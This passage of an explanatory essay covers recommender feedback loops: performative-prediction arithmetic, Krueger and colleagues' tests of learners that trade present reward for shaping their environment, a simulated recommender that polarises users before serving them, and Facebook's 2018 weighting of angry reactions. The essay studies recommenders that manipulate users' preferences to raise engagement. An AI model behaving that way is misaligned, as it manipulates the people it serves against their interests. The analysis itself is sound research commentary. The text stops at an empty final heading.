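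The penalty makes the model less accurate and reduces viewing. With δ = 1, people watch the videos for 1.67 and 1.11 minutes, twice what the model predicts, and total viewing falls from 6.25 minutes to 2.78. A platform that compared versions of the model by accuracy or by total viewing would choose the one without the penalty. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that strong regularisation can eliminate the meaningful stable points. In this example, a very large δ would push every prediction towards zero, and the feed would hardly promote anything.

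Hardt offers another way to control feedback when only the order of the videos matters. Engineers can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. If b is positive and the same for every video, the ranking converges to that of the stable signal, however large b is. The two videos here have different values of b, and rescaling their predictions to a root mean square of 1 after every round would leave a ratio of about 1.7 between them.

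Data that the predictions did not influence can also limit the feedback. Hardt shows that a language model retrained partly on its own text still converges to the distribution of real text if every round includes a fixed share of real text. Similarly, if half of the feed's training data came from people who saw the videos without promotion, the predictions would settle at 1.67 and 1.11. The ratio is again 1.5, but here the predictions are not systematically half of what people watch.

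### Estimating the feedback from successive models

A platform could estimate b from its own retraining records. Under Hardt's assumptions, three consecutive predictions for a video are enough:

b = (1 + δ) · (f(t+2) − f(t+1)) / (f(t+1) − f(t))

Without a penalty, the provocative video's predictions run 0, 1, 1.8. The first change is 1 and the second is 0.8, so b is 0.8. The calm video's predictions run 0, 1, 1.2, so its b is 0.2. The stable part, s = (1 + δ)·f(t+1) − b·f(t), is 1 for both. A platform that ranked videos by s instead of by predicted viewing would rank these two equally.

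Hardt instead uses the estimate to work out, from penalised predictions, where retraining would have settled without the penalty. For the two videos, this would turn 0.83 and 0.56 back into 5 and 1.25. If the platform then promoted videos according to those figures, it would undo the penalty's effect.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If a news event raised the calm video's stable appeal from 1 to 1.6 just before the second retraining, the predictions for it would be 0, 1 and 1.8, the same as for the provocative video, and the formula would give its b as 0.8 instead of the true 0.2. Hardt acknowledges that such drift breaks the estimate. The formula also assumes unlimited data. In practice, random variation would obscure the small changes between models that have nearly settled. The paper is purely mathematical and does not estimate b for any real feed.

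### Does the ranking survive?

Hardt draws a reassuring conclusion from the theory. Even if a click depends 90% on where the feed displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. The arithmetic is right. If q is an item's quality, f is the prediction that determines its placement, and its clicks are 0.1q + 0.9f, the stable prediction is 0.1q/(1 − 0.9) = q. But the process is slow, because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. Reducing the error to a tenth of its original size takes 22 rounds.

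This depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives by their stable signal, but under Hardt's formula for uneven feedback, the order can change. If the calm video has twice the stable appeal, s = 2, and everything else stays as before, it settles at 2.5, while the provocative video, with half its appeal, still settles at 5. A penalty above 0.4 would rank the calm video first again, but the engineers would have to estimate each video's b to know that.

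Even when retraining preserves the ranking, the stable signal s may not measure quality. Hardt suggests that it might represent a video's quality, but in the equations it is only the part of viewing that does not depend on the prediction. People may watch an enraging video for longer wherever it appears. If its s is 2, a calm video's is 1, and both have a b of 0.5, retraining settles at 4 and 2, which puts the enraging video first. That ranking accurately reflects the viewers' appetite for outrage, but watch time does not show whether they would endorse that appetite on reflection.

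The theory also assumes that viewers react only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the population's state also depend on its previous state. In one of its examples, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current prediction. Retraining converges if ε is below ½ and fails if it is above, whereas without memory of the previous outcome it would converge for any ε below 1. A feed could produce such memory by forming habits. Suppose each minute that people watched a video in the last round adds 0.1 minutes in this one. Without a penalty, the provocative video then settles at 10 minutes instead of 5, and the calm one at 1.43 instead of 1.25. If each minute added 0.3, viewing of the provocative video would grow without limit. Retraining can therefore fail to converge when a feed changes its viewers'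 tastes.

### Stable does not mean good for viewers

Perdomo and colleagues proved that when a model's influence is weak and the loss is well behaved, its stable point is close to the model with the lowest performative risk. But performative risk measures the model's errors, and viewers whose watch time is easy to predict can still be unhappy with what they watched.

When predictions strongly influence behavior, a stable model may not predict well. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, whatever effect the predictions have, but these predictions may explain none of the variation in what people do. In an extreme case, readers reply with exactly the probability p that the feed predicts. Every prediction is then correct on average, and the average squared error is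 p(1 − p). A prediction of 50% for everyone is stable but has the largest possible error, 0.25. Predictions of 0% and 100% are also stable and have no error. Plain retraining would stay at whichever prediction it started with, and being correct on average would not distinguish a feed nobody replies to from one everybody replies to.

Platforms can also reach a kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. In a stable mixture, no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture causes. Farina and Perdomo show that for any convex loss there are mixtures as close to stable as one likes, however people respond to the models. This holds even when people respond by getting angry, so stability is not evidence that a feed serves them well.

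In the warning-label example, instead of alternating between extreme predictions, the platform could predict exactly ½ half the time and just below ½ the rest of the time. The label would then appear half the time, and the post would anger readers whenever the label was missing. This mixture is almost stable, because no single prediction would do noticeably better on the resulting data, and its average squared error is about 0.25. Always predicting ½ would also give an error of 0.25, but the label would always appear and nobody would get angry. That prediction is not stable, because with readers calm, the next retraining would lower it to zero and the label would disappear.

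## Simulated recommenders that change their users

Plain retraining can favour a provocative video even when the system gets no reward for influencing viewers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that systems that maximise clicks learn to change people's preferences. He argued that predictable users bring in more revenue because it is easier to show them items they will click, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The system can therefore gain by making users more extreme, which Russell wrote was already happening.

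In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences but doubted that existing ones did, because changing people is hard and the gain would probably be tiny compared with random noise and the gain from showing people what they already like. A commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a by-product. On this account, the system would show the same content even if it didn't affect anyone's views. Another commenter, nora, replied that Russell's conclusion follows if preferences are malleable and the algorithms can detect this, and thought both were probably true.

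Russell's argument also needs people who reliably click on something the platform can supply, because a reader who predictably ignores everything earns it nothing.

Reallyeli suggested an experiment to separate the two explanations. The system would choose between an item people are likely to click and one they are less likely to click but that polarises those who do. A system that maximises immediate clicks would always choose the first. Several researchers have given learners similar choices, but with simulated users.

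### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments that they call unit tests, after the checks programmers run on small pieces of code. In each, a learner can score better later by accepting a worse score now, and it passes if it doesn't use this strategy. The tests are so simple that a learner is very unlikely to pass just because it can't find the strategy.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, it drops to zero at the next step, so y₁ is exactly zero and the learner can predict it perfectly.

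If the learner predicts a for y₂, its average loss on that number is 1 + a². Predicting just over 0.5 raises this loss from 1 to about 1.25 but removes a loss of σ² at the next step. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2 per step, while one that keeps predicting just over 0.5 has an average loss of about 1.25. The second learner does better whenever σ² is above 0.25. In a feed, y₁ might represent the clicks of an erratic reader, and the exaggerated prediction might be a recommendation that does badly today but makes her clicks consistent tomorrow.

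Gradient descent should not find this shortcut. The slope of 1 + a² is 2a, which always pushes the prediction back towards zero, and the shortcut does not lower the loss until the next step.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here an agent plays against its own previous action, for these rewards:

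| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more now but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. Despite the names, the researchers wanted the agent to defect, because they set it to maximise only its current reward. An agent that cooperates accepts a lower reward now to put its environment into a state that gives higher rewards later, as a recommender might do with its users.

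### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues ran both tests with and without population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Each learner trains in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, called the interval. An outer loop then scores all the learners and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It copies both their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and their learned parameters, so it can spread a behaviour directly. It then changes every learner's hyperparameters slightly at random, and training resumes.

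Without the outer loop, the plain learners passed both tests and almost never took the shortcut. With it, they often failed, even though the loss and reward were the same. Failures were more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that finds the shortcut by chance. In the supervised test, a learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has a lower average loss at the next step. The outer loop may then copy it before gradient descent brings its prediction back to zero.

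Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop selected among them after every step, so its time horizon was as short as theirs. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns ½, but the original defector earns −½. By the same reward table, both defectors then earn −½ while the cooperators still earn 0, and within a few more steps the outer loop has replaced both defectors with cooperators. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards even though it lowers the current one.

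To test whether population-based training was the only cause, the researchers replaced it with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon is enough to reveal the incentive.

A myopic learner can also fail without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only immediate rewards and to act at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it failed by cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those five, it failed in 10, and it was still failing in some runs of 50,000 steps. It failed only when the first state was "cooperate" and the agent started with one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −½; otherwise it always learned to defect.

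This can happen because the agent pools rewards from two different periods. While it mostly cooperates, cooperating earns −0.05 on average and defecting earns 0.45. While it mostly defects, cooperating earns −0.95 and defecting earns −0.45. Defecting is better by 0.5 in both periods, but the agent does most of its cooperating in the good period and most of its defecting in the bad one. The two actions can therefore look equally good when pooled, and in the failed runs both estimates stayed around −0.07. A myopic feed could make a similar mistake if it showed enraging posts mostly to readers whom its earlier posts had stirred up. It would credit today's post with replies that the earlier posts had made more likely.

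### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward to make its environment more rewarding later, the benefit goes to a competitor, the next learner there. The outer loop should therefore be less likely to copy the learner that made the sacrifice.

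Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of the plain learners. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with only 10 learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

### A simulated news service

The third experiment comes closer to a feed. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. When a user arrives, the recommender predicts what she will click and puts one article at the top. If x is her type and y is the type of the top article, two things then change:

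loyalty(x) increases by 0.03 × interest(x, y)

interest(x, y) increases by 0.003

The simulation then rescales that user type's interests to a fixed overall size, so the type's interest in other articles shrinks. The first rule represents people returning to a service that shows them what they like. The second represents exposure making a topic more interesting.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own audience, and repeated this in 20 trials with and without an outer loop, which replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. The recommenders got no reward for clicks, so changing its audience could help a recommender only by making the audience easier to predict.

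The outer loop raised accuracy faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. The audience typically collapsed to a single user type after a few hundred steps. Recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their users less than ordinary ones did when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the opportunity to change their users.

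The experiment shows that a recommender's training process can affect how much it changes its users, even when the measure of success stays the same. But the researchers built in the possibility of change by writing rules under which every recommendation alters the user who receives it. The results also held only when the types of user began in roughly equal numbers and loyalties changed faster than interests.

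Adding context swapping to the outer loop had no noticeable effect on how much the recommenders changed their users, and using it without the outer loop mainly made learning harder. In the small tests, every copy of the environment works the same way, but the simulated audiences become different from one another over time. A recommender that moves between them may therefore need to behave differently with each.

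Real platforms do use outer loops. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes one at YouTube, in which language models propose changes to the model that ranks videos. A fast loop screens the proposals offline, and a slow loop then tests the remaining ones on users and evaluates them by business metrics. On YouTube's overall metric, the resulting improvements beat 64% of the changes that engineers had launched by hand on the same part of the site in the previous six months. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar projects.

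Such a loop could reward a version for changing its users only if it counted the benefit in that version's results. In the news simulation, each recommender kept its own audience until the next comparison. A platform that kept users with the same version for months would also credit later effects to the version that caused them, but moving users between versions every day would spread those effects across the other versions' results.

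### Polarise first, satisfy later

A recommender that plans ahead can benefit from changing people even without an outer loop. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls it user tampering when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. By the paper's definition, a recommender exploits tampering if it sometimes recommends something it would not have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. Reallyeli's question can then be stated precisely as whether training would have produced the same system if extreme content did not change people's views.

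Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Every click earns a reward of 1. The five users differ in how likely they are to click on each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
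| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, when a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises by a random factor, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

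The recommender learned by Q-learning, this time with future rewards counting almost as much as immediate ones. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It could not polarise the centrist user, and mostly recommended what that user already liked. The three phases also appeared with users who were not part of the training.

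A rough calculation shows how this strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles would get only 0.7 clicks but raise her chance to the 75% ceiling, and the remaining 23 left-wing articles would then get 17.25, for a total of about 18. Showing the right-wing articles first loses about two clicks, which take time to recover. In a session of 13 recommendations, both strategies would get 5.2 clicks. A myopic learner would not show the first right-wing article, because it has a 10% chance of a click and a left-wing one has 40%.

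This is the choice reallyeli proposed, and the recommender took the polarising item. But a simple rule earned a similar reward without tampering on purpose. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then stayed with the most successful one. This rule probably polarised some users as well, since about a third of its random choices would come from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that repeated training still led to the tampering strategy when policies that didn't tamper could do about as well.

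The experiment used simple Q-learning because, unlike the deep neural networks that large platforms use, it provably converges to the best available strategy. The results therefore show that tampering is close to the best strategy in a world where opposing articles make people more partisan, but not that a network trained on a real platform would discover this strategy among thousands of other influences on clicks. A comment on zdgroff's post points out, however, that Facebook experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. This suggests some planning ahead, though it was unclear whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

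### Estimating and penalising the change

Carroll, Russell and their colleagues tried to predict such changes before anyone deploys a recommender. They trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences from her history and uses them to predict her next choice. The researchers can then simulate how users' choices and preferences would develop under a new recommender.

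A predicted change in a user's preferences may not be bad, since people also change on their own. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each outcome with two cautious reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. They treat the second as an approximation of her natural development. An item scores well if she would also have valued it under those preferences. To train a safer recommender, they add the two scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight.

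They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130°. Users' preferences shifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices less random near 80° and 270°, so that moving users there would increase engagement. The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on these users, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

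| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty drove users' preferences into one small region. It earned the most engagement, but on average its users ended up with items they would have disliked under either set of reference preferences. The myopic recommender moved users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

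The penalty raised the long-term recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because training maximised that sum. The penalty also cut engagement by 30%, to below the level of the plain myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it could matter to a company that sells advertising.

A real platform could not observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the learned model of users. The penalty worked almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that recommender's manipulation look much less harmful than it was.

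Another approach removes the reward for changing people without penalising change itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this by calculating the reward from the preferences the user would have had after some default action. For the strong left user, each left-wing article would count as having a 40% chance of a click, however partisan she had become. Showing seven right-wing articles first would then score 9.9 instead of about 18, and showing only left-wing articles would still score 12, so training would no longer favour tampering.

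Farquhar and colleagues warn that such a recommender may still change people as a side effect. Their method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and they know of no way to prove that. It also depends on knowing how preferences would have developed after the default action, which experiments cannot establish beyond a single step. So the designers would have to rely on a model of their users, as Carroll and colleagues do.

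### Looking for the effect in real people

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looked for signs that a real company, Amazon, had made it harder for its customers to change their tastes. It analyzed about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, applies when a user goes from unusually high to unusually low interest in a category such as thrillers. The measure adds up the interest she shows in that category along the way, so a higher figure means she had to rate more books, or rate them more highly, before her change of taste became visible.

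After adjustment for how many books people rated, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the whole period. The measure covered only about 50,000 of some 15 million users, because it works only for people who rate many books and whose tastes change. The data contain ratings but not recommendations, so changes in Amazon's catalogue or its customers might also explain the rise. A higher barrier does not show that people became easier to predict. Rystrøm acknowledges that the evidence is not conclusive.

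Records like these are generally hard to interpret. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that if a system keeps learning while people use it, it is difficult to tell whether the system learned about its users, the users changed, or the system taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. To help with this, Zdgroff proposed having one group use a recommender and another go without, then putting both in the same environment to see which was more predictable. As reallyeli replied, even a clear difference would show only that recommenders make people predictable, not that training had selected for this.

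### Users without emotions

The simulated users have interests, preferences and sometimes loyalties, but no emotions. A left-wing reader who gets seven right-wing articles in a row becomes more partisan without becoming angry, and she never closes the app. If each of those articles had a 6% chance of making her leave for good, the seven-article plan in the earlier calculation would get slightly fewer clicks on average than the 12 the recommender could get without it. So a fairly small amount of annoyance could remove the incentive to tamper. Anger could also strengthen the incentive if it made her reply more, but these simulations count only choices and clicks.

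Newer simulations use language models to play the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each user has a memory and a psychological profile based on a real person's history, and the profile changes as the user receives recommendations. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes a simulator that separates actions driven by taste from actions driven by emotion. Researchers could use it to test whether a recommender learns to provoke users by training the same recommender with and without the emotional actions. The result would depend on how accurately the language model imitates an angry person.

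Real people also respond to what they think the algorithm is learning. In a laboratory experiment, Cen, Ilyas and Allen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they looked at each item. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. A reader who knows that angry replies bring more enraging posts may stop replying, and the system would then gain less from provoking her than a simulation without such readers predicts.

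## Facebook's extra weight for emotional reactions

Facebook's engineers set the value of emotional reactions in the ranking formula by hand, whereas the simulated recommenders learned that changing people increased their reward. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress in 2021.

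In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that in 2017 Facebook's formula began to count each of these reactions as five likes. In public, the company said only that reactions counted a little more than likes.

People were posting and talking to each other less, and Facebook wanted to reverse that. The company also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt, and at one point a live video could count up to 600 times. Its staff reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so a reaction signals a stronger emotional impression than a like. This reasoning treats strong emotion as a sign of value, whether the emotion is positive or negative. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a user that people could use the angry reaction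 to show they disliked a post, although doing so would make Facebook show them more posts like it.

Staff saw the risk early. One asked whether the new weighting would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced. According to Merrill and Oremus, a staff member also warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

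### The 2018 scale

Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and Facebook's researchers never fully worked out why. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe a fear inside the company that people might eventually stop using it. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a measure that gives points to the ways people respond to posts and to each other. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of that year:

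| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Response to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as substantial if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook could then multiply the points based on how close the two people were, such as by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report a slightly different scale, with 30 points for an event response and 5 for a reply to an invitation, but the points for likes, reactions and comments are the same in both versions.

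Suppose that a calm post and a provocative one each get 200 interactions, all between friends, and that friends' interactions count in full. The interaction counts below are invented, but the points follow the 2018 scale.

| Interaction | Calm post | Points | Provocative post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 170 | 170 | 80 | 80 |
| Reactions | 20 "love" | 100 | 70 "angry" | 350 |
| Plain reshares | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
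| Substantial comments | 8 | 240 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 520 | 200 | 1,430 |

The provocative post scores 2.75 times as much for the same number of interactions. Comments account for 63% of its points and angry reactions for 24%. A birth announcement with 70 "love" reactions and 30 warm comments would also score 1,430 if its other interactions were the same.

The multipliers for closeness could reverse the order. If all the interactions with the provocative post were between strangers, it would score 429, less than the calm post. If they were between members of the same group, it would score 715, still more than the calm post. The scale therefore gave full weight to quarrels between friends and much less to quarrels between strangers.

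### Where the weights came from

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supported the adjustment for closeness. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, objected that the document describing this work did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Someone may value comments from friends in general but not the hostile ones.

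The staff also ran predictions from experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, estimating how many further posts people would write after getting a given amount of feedback. This is a different reason for rewarding a reaction, because it values the activity that the reaction generates, whether or not anyone enjoyed the reaction. More posts would also give the ranking models more data, but the documents describe them as a remedy for falling activity, not as a source of training data.

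Neither reason clearly justified giving points for angry reactions. The experiments that Metz describes added likes and comments, so they could not show whether an angry reaction also encourages people to post. It may well discourage them. Merrill and Oremus report that later research at Facebook found users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their posts, whether from friends or strangers.

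The change improved several of Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz describe tests from August 2018 in which it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. They report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while a 2019 note that Metz quotes lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both can be true because the News Feed is only part of the platform. However, in surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased how often people opened Facebook.

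### What people chose and what the model learned

The points in the table count interactions that have already happened. To rank a post for a particular user, Facebook has to predict how that user will interact with it, and the post's score is the usual weighted combination of those predictions. Facebook's staff chose the weights, and machine-learning models made the predictions from more than 10,000 signals.

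Suppose a model predicts a 3% chance that a certain user will give a post about immigration an angry reaction. With a weight of 5, this prediction adds 0.15 to the post's score. With a weight of 0 it adds nothing, and a negative weight would lower the score. The prediction is the same in all three cases. Facebook later ran an internal test, listed by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, that used p(anger), the predicted chance of an angry reaction, to reduce the influence of angry reactions on ranking. So people chose to give angry reactions extra weight, and the scale of weights doesn't show that a model learned to prefer them.

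The models learned which posts draw a response from which people. An internal study, described in a 2026 BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, found that people engage disproportionately with content that touches on their moral beliefs, especially when it outrages them. According to the study, "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Engineers had built in that presumption by rewarding engagement, and the models then picked out the content that fitted it without anyone having to look for outrage. Ruofan Ding, a former engineer on TikTok's recommendation system, told the BBC that every post was just an ID number to the engineers there.

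Hagey and Horwitz describe a part of Facebook's formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's place in a user's feed if the system calculated that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore gain from an argument among people its first viewer would never meet. Downstream MSI had a longer horizon than one person's click, but unlike the simulated recommenders, it rewarded posts for spreading rather than for changing readers' tastes.

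In early tests, reducing this component for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. After briefing Zuckerberg that April, she reported his position as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Facebook thus used MSI both to order posts and to decide which ranking changes to keep. In making those decisions, its managers acted as an outer loop. They were likely to reject a change that calmed the feed but reduced comments, even if the model was myopic and its predictions were accurate.

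### Publishers and parties adapt

Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service could choose only among fixed types of article. On Facebook, publishers and politicians could change what they wrote once they saw which posts ranked higher, so the ranking formula also affected how many provocative posts they wrote.

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were substantial and all the shares were plain, together they would have scored as much as 545,000 likes on the 2018 scale, or 163,500 if everyone involved was a stranger. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to make bad content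 or underperform. BuzzFeed also had its own reasons to complain, as it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year.

A Facebook researcher checked the complaint that November, in a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" In the memo, which Metz describes, the researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains got more clicks when they had more negative comments. Widely seen stories tend to collect more comments and more clicks, so the correlation does not prove that hostility caused the clicks. But a publisher that noticed the pattern would have had a reason to provoke hostile comments, which also earned points in the ranking. The researcher predicted that some publishers would do this even though it would harm their audience's wellbeing.

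Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted their posts to the new algorithm. In April 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and the team explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. According to Polskie Radio, a Facebook employee wrote that extremist parties in several countries celebrated the way the new algorithm rewarded their provocation.

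The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and blaming Facebook was convenient for a party that had turned negative. In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the analytics firm Sotrender examined the public posts of Poland's main parties. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, which supports the claim that negativity helped posts spread. But the parties' own behaviour fits the team's account less well. Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. The team's account could still be right, because Sotrender looked only at official pages and Facebook's researchers did not name the party that gave the estimate.

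Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local American parties from 2016 to 2021. The study found that engagement with Republican pages rose markedly on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. Its researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but could not confirm it without seeing the algorithm. People shared attacks on Twitter too, though. In The Washington Post, researchers who had analysed nearly 3 million American tweets and Facebook posts wrote that people shared posts about the opposing party, almost all of them negative, about twice as often as posts about their own.

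### From five points to none

Facebook first cut the weight of every reaction from 5 to 4 in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and toxic political posts. They also found that political figures were exploiting the reaction. That April, the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus could not establish how it was used or what effect it had.

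Demotion didn't work on the highest-scoring posts. The average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Such a post stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved its score.

In 2019, staff proposed giving different reactions different weights, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because they did not want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5. That autumn it reduced "angry" to 0 and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Public relations played a part in this last change. A July 2020 planning document that Metz quotes records a discussion with the communications team about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

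After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change, according to the company's data scientists. This is the best evidence that the weight had made the feed worse, because Facebook changed the formula and measured the result. However, the change in anger's weight may not explain the whole result, because the same revision raised the weights of two other reactions and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each counted as much as 15 likes, and deleted comments.

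The steady activity suggests that the weight on anger had been rewarding posts that drew angry reactions without increasing use of Facebook. This is plausible because angry reactions were rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points per reaction, anger supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. Removing those points would hardly affect most posts, but it could greatly affect the few that received most of the angry reactions.

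Even those posts still earned other rewards. If only the weights for "love" and "angry" change in the earlier example, the calm post scores 460 and the provocative one 1,080, which is 2.35 times as much, down from 2.75. Most of the remaining advantage comes from comments. A year after the change, the head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, which did well with emotional posts, told the Washington Post that the party had not noticed much difference.

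### Was anger singled out?

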